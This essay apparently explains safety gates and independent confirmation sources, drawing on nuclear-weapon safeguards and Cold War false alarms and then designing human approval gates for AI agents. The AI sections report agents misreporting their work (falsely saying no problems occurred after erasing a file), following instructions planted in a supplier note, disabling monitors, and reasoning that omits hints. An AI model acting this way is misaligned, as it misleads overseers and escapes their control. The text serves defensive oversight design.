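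Longer codes help protect the stored value. Alberico and colleagues forbid 1 and 0 as codes for a weapon's armed and safe states. They call for patterns of at least four bits that aren't exact inverses of each other, chosen so that three flipped bits can't turn "safe" into "armed". (Meeting both conditions takes at least five bits, because two four-bit patterns that differ in four places are always inverses.) For example, 00101 could mean safe and 11011 armed. Any of the other 30 patterns signals an error and returns the system to its safe state. But the software still has to compare the stored pattern with the right one, and that comparison again gives a single yes or no.

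### Signals that an accident is unlikely to produce

Designers of nuclear weapons face an extreme version of this problem, since a weapon must not detonate even if the aircraft carrying it crashes and burns. The Department of Defense relies mostly on passive safeguards, which don't depend on a device detecting the accident and reacting in time. Leveson attributes the success of these designs to simple mechanical parts and three principles. *Isolation* uses barriers to keep electrical energy away from the detonators. *Inoperability* ensures that parts essential to a detonation stop working before the barriers fail. *Incompatibility* requires the signal that opens a barrier to be unlike anything an accident would generate.

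In *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, Spray and Cooper (1993) explain how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, achieve incompatibility. A *unique signal* is a sequence of 24 events of two types, A and B, which arrive one at a time at a safety device called a strong link. The device typically holds the correct sequence as a row of steel teeth. Each correct event moves the device forward one position, and a single wrong event locks it in the safe position.

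If an accident produced As and Bs like a fair coin, it would generate the right sequence about once in 17 million attempts. Spray and Cooper warn against this assumption, because the layout of a weapon's cables and circuits makes some responses to damage more likely than others, and nobody can know in advance which ones. Their first example is a bad sequence of 23 As followed by one B. A damaged circuit that happens to produce A 23 times out of 24 would generate it with probability

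(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

or about 1 in 64. A sequence that alternates between A and B is worse still, because a live wire swinging between two contacts could reproduce it.

The remedy is a sequence that no simple bias favours, with equal numbers of As and Bs and, as nearly as possible, equal numbers of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. If each event in an accident depends on at most the one before it, Spray and Cooper's formula gives their balanced example a probability of at most about 1 in 8 million, whatever the bias. Accidents can also follow longer patterns, so Spray and Cooper add rules against repetition, symmetry and runs of more than four identical events. The length of 24 events includes a margin for unrecognised weaknesses.

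These figures apply to a device that allows one attempt. Some strong links can be reset remotely, and Spray and Cooper plan for an electrical fault that lasts 30 days. If such a fault could run through a 24-event sequence every second, it would make 2.6 million attempts and have more than a one in four chance of succeeding. One resettable device used 47 events instead.

The sequence also has to show that a person intended the command. Spray and Cooper want it kept out of the system until someone inserts it, for example on a memory key. The cables and computers between the key reader and the strong link can then fail in almost any way without releasing the sequence by accident, because they don't contain it. For the same reason, they must pass on one event at a time and never store the whole sequence. Crews train with a different sequence, since a real one might remain in memory after the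 exercise.

The protection ends as soon as someone inserts the key. Modern designs therefore have a second, independent safety system with a different sequence. In some weapons, sensors release that sequence only after they detect the conditions of a real flight.

### Command interleaving

Williams applies the same idea to embedded devices (small computers inside other equipment). *Command interleaving* splits a hazardous operation into hardware steps and requires an outside message before each one. The three messages come from at least two independent sources and supply a person's authorisation, sensor evidence that conditions are right, and the final trigger.

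For the airlock it might work like this:

1. At first the motor's controller has no power and can't accept settings. The crew member's authorisation arrives, and the software switches the controller on.
2. The sensors report that the inner door is closed and the pressures match. The software sets up the controller with data from both messages.
3. The command to open arrives with the last part of the code. The software checks again that it has received all three messages, then passes the code to the controller, which runs the motor.

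The controller doesn't work without the codes, much as a lock doesn't turn without the right key. The software never stores the codes or compares them with a correct copy. If a fault makes the processor jump straight to the last step, the processor has no code to pass on, and the controller isn't ready to receive one.

It also helps to switch on each part only when it is needed. Suppose radiation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping any given bit during some period, and that a flip in either of two bits looks like a trigger. If the hardware responds to triggers all the time, the chance of a false start is about 1 in 5,000. If a third bit must also flip before the hardware responds, the chance is

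2 × (1/10,000)² = 1 in 50 million.

This assumes that the flips are independent. That is reasonable when radiation causes them, but Spray and Cooper's warning about biased failures applies when the cause is a crash or fire.

Williams concludes that the design withstands any two faults of the kind that a harsh environment causes. He bases this on a step-by-step analysis of which states a fault could lead to, without tests on a real device. The analysis excludes cyberattacks and does not address whether the person was right to authorise the operation. The person may also give authorisation long in advance, as when a driver turns on automatic emergency braking. That is not enough for a confirmation step, where the person has to approve the particular command.

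### A gate for an AI agent

AI agents need a different kind of gate because they fail differently from damaged circuits. Radiation flips bits at random, but an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way to finish its task. The sequences in nuclear weapons are usually unclassified, because they only have to be unlikely to occur in an accident, so an agent that found one in a manual could send it. An agent's gate therefore needs an approval that the agent can't produce even if it knows exactly how the gate works.

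A gate that software cannot open alone can't rely on the agent's language model for enforcement. A plain-language instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" can't block a command if the model misreads the instruction or follows a contrary one on a web page.

In the online shop example, where the agent wanted to delete old orders from the live database, a gate outside the model could let the agent's own account read the database but not delete anything. To request a deletion, the agent sends the command to a separate program that it can't modify, and only this program has a password that permits deletions. The program shows the command to the reviewer. If the reviewer approves it, using a phone or hardware key that the agent can't reach, the program carries out the deletion. A button in the reviewer's web browser isn't enough if the agent can control that browser, because the agent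 could press it. As with NASA's scripts, the request and the approval must not come from the same account.

The command that runs must also be exactly the one the person approved. Leveson describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot gave the command to fire a dummy missile at another aircraft, but the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position.

To block commands that were changed after approval, software can use a *hash*, a short string computed from the command that changes if any character does. When the reviewer approves the command, their device signs the hash with a secret key. Before running the command, the gate computes the hash again and checks the signature. If the agent requests the deletion of orders from before 2020 and later changes the year to 2026, the hashes don't match and the gate refuses to run the command.

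The text of the command is often not enough to determine what it will do, so the signed approval should cover several things:

| What the approval covers | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The full command, including dates and amounts | The agent changes the date after approval |
| The contents of any script that the command runs | The script has the same name but does something else |
| The exact system that the command affects | A command for the test database reaches the live one |
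| The largest effect allowed, such as 41,000 deleted orders | The date matches far more orders than the reviewer expected |
| An expiry time and a number that works only once | An old approval lets a new deletion through |

Leveson's missile defence example includes the mix-up in the third row. For a short time after someone connected live interceptors, the fire control computer could still send them a command meant for a simulator. For the fourth row, the gate can run the deletion provisionally, count the affected orders and undo the deletion if there are too many.

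A routine instruction doesn't count as approval. Someone who asks an agent to "tidy up the database" hasn't seen which orders it will delete and can't judge whether the date is right. Likewise, "get this job to finish" doesn't permit the agent to switch off a safety monitor that keeps stopping the job. Approval has to refer to a specific command and come after the agent has settled on it. Otherwise, a general instruction would count as approval for every command the agent considered useful for the task.

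### What a forged approval costs

A short formula shows how much these protections are worth. Let *r* be the rate of spurious commands and *b* the share of the underlying faults that also forge the approval or bypass the gate. Let *h* be the probability that the reviewer wrongly approves one of the remaining commands. The rate of unwanted executions is then

*r*(*b* + (1 − *b*)*h*)

The first term counts the commands that never reach a person, and the second counts those that a person lets through. Suppose spurious commands occur once per 10,000 hours, or 100 times per million hours. The table gives the unwanted executions per million hours for a reviewer who never makes a mistake, one who wrongly approves 5% of spurious commands, and one who wrongly approves 95%.

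| Share of faults that forge the approval (*b*) | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.05 | *h* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.95 | 95.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.5 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the second reviewer, a gate that software can't open alone lets through 5 spurious commands per million hours. If one fault in ten also forges the approval (*b* = 0.1), the number rises to 14.5. Training the reviewer can't bring it below 10, because the 10 commands with forged approvals never reach the reviewer. There is little point in reducing *b* below 0.01, since forged approvals then add only about one unwanted execution per million hours and most of the others come from the reviewer's mistakes.

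The third reviewer approves almost everything, perhaps out of habit or because a false reading makes each command look correct. With this reviewer, even a perfect gate stops only 5 of every 100 spurious commands. Reducing *b* from 0.1 to 0 prevents only 0.5 unwanted executions per million hours, compared with 9.5 for the second reviewer.

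## What makes a source of information independent

A source of information is independent if it is unlikely to be wrong in the same way when the computer is wrong.

Independence comes in degrees because it depends on how likely two sources are to be wrong in the same way. It also depends on the fault. Two pressure gauges on separate cables are independent when a cable breaks, but not when the factory has calibrated both wrongly. A matching error is the kind that persuades the reviewer to approve the command, whereas a gauge that goes blank while the computer misreads the pressure at least shows that something is wrong.

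Besides being independent, a useful source must be able to show the event in question in time for the person to decide. A weather forecast is independent of a reactor's control computer, but it can't show whether a valve should open.

### What a second warning is worth

Suppose a computer monitors for a rare event, such as an attack or a burst pipe, and a person must confirm the response. Each time the computer checks, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event is happening. The computer detects 99% of events and gives a false warning in 1 of every 1,000 checks when nothing is happening.

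Over 100 million occasions, about 1,000 real events will occur, and the computer will warn of 990 of them. It will also give about 100,000 false warnings, so roughly 1% of its warnings (990 of about 101,000) will be correct.

A second source that is equally good, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the computer's, will also warn in 980 of the 990 real cases but in only 100 of the 100,000 false ones. When both warn, the chance that the event is real is 980 in 1,080, or about 91%.

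If the second source instead repeats half of the computer's false warnings, it will warn in 50,000 of the false cases. The chance that the two warnings are correct is then 980 in 50,980, or about 2%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the second one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

odds after both warnings = odds before × (0.99 / 0.001) × (*d* / *s*)

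Here *d* is the share of real events that the second source shows, and *s* is the share of the computer's false warnings that it repeats. The formula assumes that the two sources miss real events independently. The ratio *d*/*s* is 990 for the fully independent source and about 2 for the one that repeats half of the false warnings.

| Share of the computer's false warnings that the second source repeats (*s*) | Chance that the event is real if both warn | Share of false warnings that the second source exposes |
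|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 50% |
| All | 1% | None |

The last column also gives the share of false alarms caught by a reviewer who refuses whenever the second source reports nothing, and it falls much more slowly than the middle column. A source that shares one error in a hundred with the first is still very good at stopping false alarms. But when it agrees with the first, the alarm is about as likely to be false as true, which is poor grounds for a drastic act.

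Silence is also informative when the source is partly dependent. If a source that repeats half of the false warnings stays silent, the chance of a real event drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the independent source. But the partly dependent source stays silent for only half of the false warnings, which are the cases where the reviewer needs it to be silent.

### Tracing the chain

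*s* is hard to measure because the failures are rare. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a review from the British government's defence laboratory, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) found no standard way to assess how much protection a particular technique gives. A designer can instead trace both sources from the screen back to the physical world and mark every part they share.

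Take a reviewer who must decide whether to open a relief valve because the computer reports high pressure:

| What the two sources share | How one fault can mislead both | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor | The gauge sticks at a high value | A gauge of another type, or the temperature |
| The power supply | Every instrument on the circuit drifts | An instrument on a separate supply |
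| The processing | A program converts two good readings wrongly | The raw signal from before the conversion |
| The transmission | A faulty link changes the numbers on their way to the screen | A phone call to someone at the other end |
| The assumptions | Everyone has learned that a certain signal means high pressure, and it doesn't always | A measurement that doesn't rely on that signal |

Shared assumptions are the easiest to miss, because they aren't on any wiring diagram. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which was normal. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut the engines down too early. A reviewer who had been told the same thing and was watching the leg signals live would have approved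 the shutdown. An altitude measurement would have shown that the craft was still in the air.

Extra copies of a program share its mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Ariane 5 rocket that carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. The active unit shut down when a number grew too large for it to handle, and the backup had already shut down for the same reason. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as the plane touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the automatic brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, braked manually, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this problem, which was good evidence that the fault was rare but didn't show that it would affect only one computer at a time.

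Separate programs do better, but they still tend to share faults. In an experiment by John Knight and Leveson, 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and the programs had more faults in common than they would have had if the faults were independent. Ashmore and colleagues describe a later study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website, in which combining versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. One plausible reason is that good programmers avoid careless slips, which differ from person to person, but still make mistakes on the difficult cases that mislead everyone. Both studies used students or hobbyists, so the results may not carry over to aircraft software. But if the requirements are wrong, even the best programmers will all build in the same error.

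### Heat and radar

The US missile warning system tries to avoid a shared weakness by using two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical phenomena, a practice called *dual phenomenology*. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor and radars on the ground then track the missile as a solid object.

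Few harmless things look like a missile to both an infrared sensor and a radar. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar track of a missile. In October 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The moon would not have produced the infrared signal of hundreds of rocket motors burning over the Soviet Union.

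The practice causes delay because the second kind of evidence arrives later. Hart and Goldwater expected the satellites to detect a launch shortly after it happened. The Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, would follow within minutes. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles would detect them several minutes after launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine may take less. At the first sign of attack, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, therefore sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a step it could easily reverse. Sending the bombers on a nuclear mission required many further decisions by senior civilian and military leaders.

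Using two kinds of sensor also doesn't help with a question about something neither one measures. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of a training exercise. The possible impact points of one missile seemed to include the United States, and officers held an emergency conference about it. Heat sensors and radar could both confirm the launch, but neither could show what the Soviet crew intended.

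Warnings without an attack were routine, so a single warning was weak evidence of an attack, as in the Bayes example. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 conferences about harmless signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack.

### November 1979: test data in the computer

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that evaluated missile warnings. The computers automatically sent the warning to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, where the same attack appeared on screens. The matching displays at the three command centres therefore counted as one source by the test of independence.

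Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a report attached to Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that some sensor data reached SAC and the Pentagon directly, without going through NORAD's computers. Within 60 seconds, officials at both places noticed that these data didn't match the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

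The words "working normally" are essential to this check because a blank screen is evidence of peace only if the sensor behind it would have shown an attack. Someone therefore has to confirm that the sensor and its link are working.

According to Brown, the officers concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared. The two figures may refer to different events. (According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which contradicts both accounts.) By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

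Investigators never established exactly how the error happened. After months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that nobody could reproduce the precise failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). The Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million to keep test data out of the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors. The officers on duty hadn't needed to know the cause, because an independent source can show that a computer is wrong long before anyone finds out why.

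### June 1980: a fault on the way to the screen

Seven months later, a fault occurred further along the chain. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

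The timeline for 3 June comes mainly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter, and from *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 within seconds; SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
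| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a conference to evaluate the data |
| 24 | The Pentagon calls a higher-level conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

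Shortly after the first conference began, a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had already hit their targets.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

The only information that came from observing the sky was that the sensors had detected nothing. This information was independent of the chip because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to each command post. If the data had gone only through NORAD's message equipment, one chip could have corrupted the evidence from both kinds of sensor.

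The objection to the pattern was a judgement about how the Soviet Union would attack. Hart and Goldwater saw the risk of relying on that judgement and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

It was lucky that the displays differed, which happened because the faulty chip inserted twos at random. In November 1979 the displays matched, and that warning was also false. So although a mismatch between displays is good evidence of a fault, a match is poor evidence of an attack when the displays share a feed.

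SAC's phone call to NORAD was a useful check because NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and showed no missiles throughout. But NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it couldn't tell SAC why SAC's display showed missiles.

An independent source of information protects only if the procedure makes the decision depend on it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the episode from declassified records and examines why it lasted half an hour when the sensors had shown nothing from the start. It finds no good reason for the second conference and concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little if people give priority to their checklists. SAC's instructions, for example, told the duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack, so the direct sensor data played no part in that decision.

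On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault, and false missiles appeared on the displays again. A software trap, meant to catch the error, failed. SAC's crews started their engines again within two minutes. NORAD formally declared the warning false after about three and a half minutes, but SAC didn't end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. It also installed a display of its own outgoing messages and changed the line check so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

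### Petrov, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the sensor on a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches. At a control centre near Moscow, the computer reported one American missile and then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm.

Petrov had some evidence from outside the computer. He first looked for visual confirmation of the launch, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that radar operators had registered no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer.

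The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) explains that Soviet ground radar could detect incoming missiles only well after their launch. In the first minutes, the screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real, so an empty screen would not have changed the odds in Bayes' rule, however independent the radar was. An empty screen becomes evidence of a false alarm only once real missiles would have been visible. Petrov said it was 23 minutes before he realised that nothing had happened.

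Much of Petrov's decision was therefore judgement. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites and found it suspicious that the warning had passed all 28 or 29 of the computer's checks. He put his odds of being right at 50-50.

His belief about American strategy was independent, because sunlight on clouds couldn't have caused it. But it would have misled him if the United States had launched five missiles by accident or as the start of a larger attack. A reviewer's expectations can be a reason to doubt a warning and look for more evidence, but they can't replace a measurement, because they fail when something unexpected happens.

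Other checks would have come after Petrov, although the popular account credits him alone with preventing a nuclear war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars before it retaliated. Podvig writes that Soviet procedure was to wait for positive confirmation of an attack, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He also warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents, so the evidence comes largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. If he is right, the Soviet system had a very independent source of confirmation, but it would have come too late to save the first targets.

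### Independent displays in nuclear plants

Control room operators need to know that something is wrong before an accident happens, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a policy on what they must be able to see and do if a plant's digital safety system fails. The policy dates from 1993, and the Commission approved its current form in 2023 in a decision on the staff paper SECY-22-0076.

The main control room must have displays and controls that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it, so that a common-cause failure is unlikely to affect both. Independence means that a failure in one can't spread to the other, and diversity means that the two work differently enough not to contain the same mistake. The displays must let operators monitor the measurements behind critical safety functions, such as cooling the core. The controls must let them start those functions by hand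 for a whole system at once, without operating each pump and valve. The 2023 version also lets an applicant propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

The rule includes controls because information is of little use to an operator who can act only through the failed computer. The crew of the Airbus at Taipei could stop the aircraft because the brake pedals still worked.

Even a display designed differently from the safety computer can share a sensor with it, so the designer still has to trace each measurement back to its source.

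### What counts as independent for AI

In the online shop example, an AI agent asks to delete 41,000 old orders. Suppose it has misunderstood a column in the database. It believes that the column holds the date of each order, but it holds the date when the customer first registered. The deletion would erase recent orders from long-standing customers. The reviewer might see any of the following:

| Information | What it shares with the agent | Would it expose the mistake? |
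|---|---|---|
| The agent's explanation | The misreading itself | No |
| A second model's opinion of that explanation | The agent's description of the data | Probably not |
| The opinion of a second model that reads the database itself | The misleading column name, and perhaps similar training | Perhaps |
| The latest payment date among the 41,000 orders, from a program that staff wrote and tested | The database | Yes |
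| The payment company's list of recent transactions | Almost nothing | Yes, even if the database is wrong |

The agent's explanation isn't independent, because any misunderstanding that produced the command also shaped the explanation. It may not even be an accurate account of why the agent acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result is still a reason to check written explanations.

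An explanation can still be useful if it points to something the reviewer can check another way. If the agent writes that the newest order in the batch is number 18204, from December 2019, the reviewer can look up that order in the payment company's records. But the agent chose that example and may have picked one that happens to fit, so the reviewer should also check a few orders at random.

A second model is a more tempting source because it is cheap to run and can read everything the agent read, but its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models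 from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. The study of 36,000 human-written programs found a similar pattern, with better versions gaining less from being combined. These findings suggest that buying the second model from another company helps, but less than a buyer might expect from the different brand name.

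The formula for two warnings also works here, where *d* is the share of correct commands the second model approves and *s* is the share of wrong commands it approves. Suppose the second model misjudges half of the cases the agent gets wrong, and in 60% of those it makes the same mistake and approves the command. Then *s* is 0.3. If the second model approves 99% of correct commands, its approval multiplies the odds that the command is right by 3.3.

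Now suppose a much simpler program compares the orders with the payment company's records. It approves only 90% of correct deletions, but it approves just 1% of wrong ones because its data come from a separate source. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that a deletion is correct by 90. The designer gains more by giving the checker different evidence than by giving it a better model.

The June 1980 reconstruction raises a similar problem for military warning systems. SAC could phone NORAD because people there had their own view of the sensors. If an AI system had produced the assessment on everyone's screen, calling headquarters might not have helped, because the people there might not have known how the system reached it either. They would have needed the satellite and radar data from before the AI system processed them.

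## What to show the reviewer

An independent source helps only if the reviewer can find it on the screen and tell what it means for the decision. A confirmation screen should let a busy person work out whether a command should run, given the original task and everything that has happened since.

In the online shop example, the agent asks to delete 41,000 orders after misreading a column in the database. A good screen might contain the following:

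| Part of the screen | What it might show | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | "Delete orders from before 2020" | The agent has drifted from the task |
| The exact action and target | Delete 41,000 rows from the live order database where "start_date" is before 2020 | A wrong date, column or database |
| The combined effect with earlier steps | An agent switched off the nightly backup nine days ago, so this deletion would remove the only copy of some orders | Harm that no single step reveals |
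| Whether anyone can undo it | Staff can restore orders from the last backup, but not those placed since | A mistake that would be permanent |
| The evidence and its source | The payment company's records show payments this year for 6,200 of these orders | A misreading of the data |
| Gaps | 1,900 of the orders have no payment record | Orders that nobody has checked |

The payment records reveal the mistake, because an order from before 2020 shouldn't normally have a payment from this year.

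### What each part is for

The screen should repeat the instruction word for word, since a summary by the agent would include any misunderstanding. The instruction itself may still be vague. Wang and colleagues give the example of "fix this bug", which doesn't specify what the agent may change. It therefore helps to list the assumptions the agent made. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues added such a list to a display for checking a web-browsing agent's work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). One participant liked seeing that the agent had picked the most common dog breed when it could have chosen others.

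The description of the action should come from the gate, which holds the real command, not from the agent. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's log listed three items added to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed the agent had added only two.

The reviewer needs to know whether a command can be undone to decide how carefully to check it. The word "reversible" is too vague, so the screen should state how long the command can be undone and what would be lost even if it is undone.

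Each piece of evidence should appear with its source beside it, so that the reviewer can judge whether one fault could have corrupted both the evidence and the command. The figures the decision depends on should be on the screen, because the reviewer may not open the sources to find them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier findings that few people open the sources behind an AI system's answer.

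Gaps need a visible mark because people easily read an empty space as "no problem". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a green tick for a requirement the agent had met, a red cross for one the findings contradicted, and a yellow question mark where the agent hadn't found enough information. The 1,900 orders without a payment record may be old, or they may be recent ones that customers paid for in cash. If the screen left them out, the reviewer might assume somebody had checked them.

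### Harm spread over several steps

The combined effect is the hardest part of the screen to produce, because no single command contains it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, illustrate the problem with an invoice example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
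3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

An ordinary prompt shows only the third step, and nothing about that step looks wrong. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an unremarkable name. The request is harmful only because of what the agent put in the file earlier.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make this connection visible. A separate program records what the agent actually does and never relies on the agent's own account. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a file *z*′ from files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the recorded origins *L* of all of them:

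*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Renaming or copying report.csv doesn't hide its origin. The rule is deliberately cautious and traces even a file of totals back to the raw rows that the agent added up, so the program must also check how the agent made the file before it can determine whether sending it would break the user's restriction.

The screen quotes the restriction, shows the file's history and lists the exact transfer. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation. The reviewer compares the statement with the restriction, "summary totals only", and can open the supporting log entries.

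To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
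| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's policy and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence (the ledger) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may make no difference to unsafe approvals. It did save about five seconds per decision.

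Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger roughly doubled the time per decision and raised false refusals from 8.3% to 14.2%. These drawbacks matter more when harmful requests are rare. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the rates stayed the same, reviewers using the ledger would have to judge about 3,200 requests to stop one more harmful request than with the plain prompt. They would also wrongly refuse about 190 more legitimate requests and spend about 15 more hours. The extra time and refusals are reasonable for commands that could destroy a company's accounts, but not for routine file edits. The rates would probably change too, since people who almost never see a harmful request are less attentive.

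The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

The participants saw correct statements about consequences, but in real use the monitoring program has to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When it wasn't given the user's own restriction, it caught 30 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120.

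The program can also block commands without asking anyone. In 120 runs with planted attacks, this cut the runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. But when the program could see only part of what the agent did, blocking every unknown case reduced completed legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong statement on the ledger, which matters because a confident summary may discourage people from checking.

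### Showing the effect of a command

A reviewer can learn very little from even an exact command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about AI coding agents misusing files. The reports covered 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. In 31 of these reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the reviewer had too little information.

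In one example, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The confirmation prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. A reviewer had to decode the script to learn that one line would change. Short commands can be just as opaque. The routine-looking "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code setup.py contains.

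The agent's own report doesn't supply the information the reviewer is missing. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

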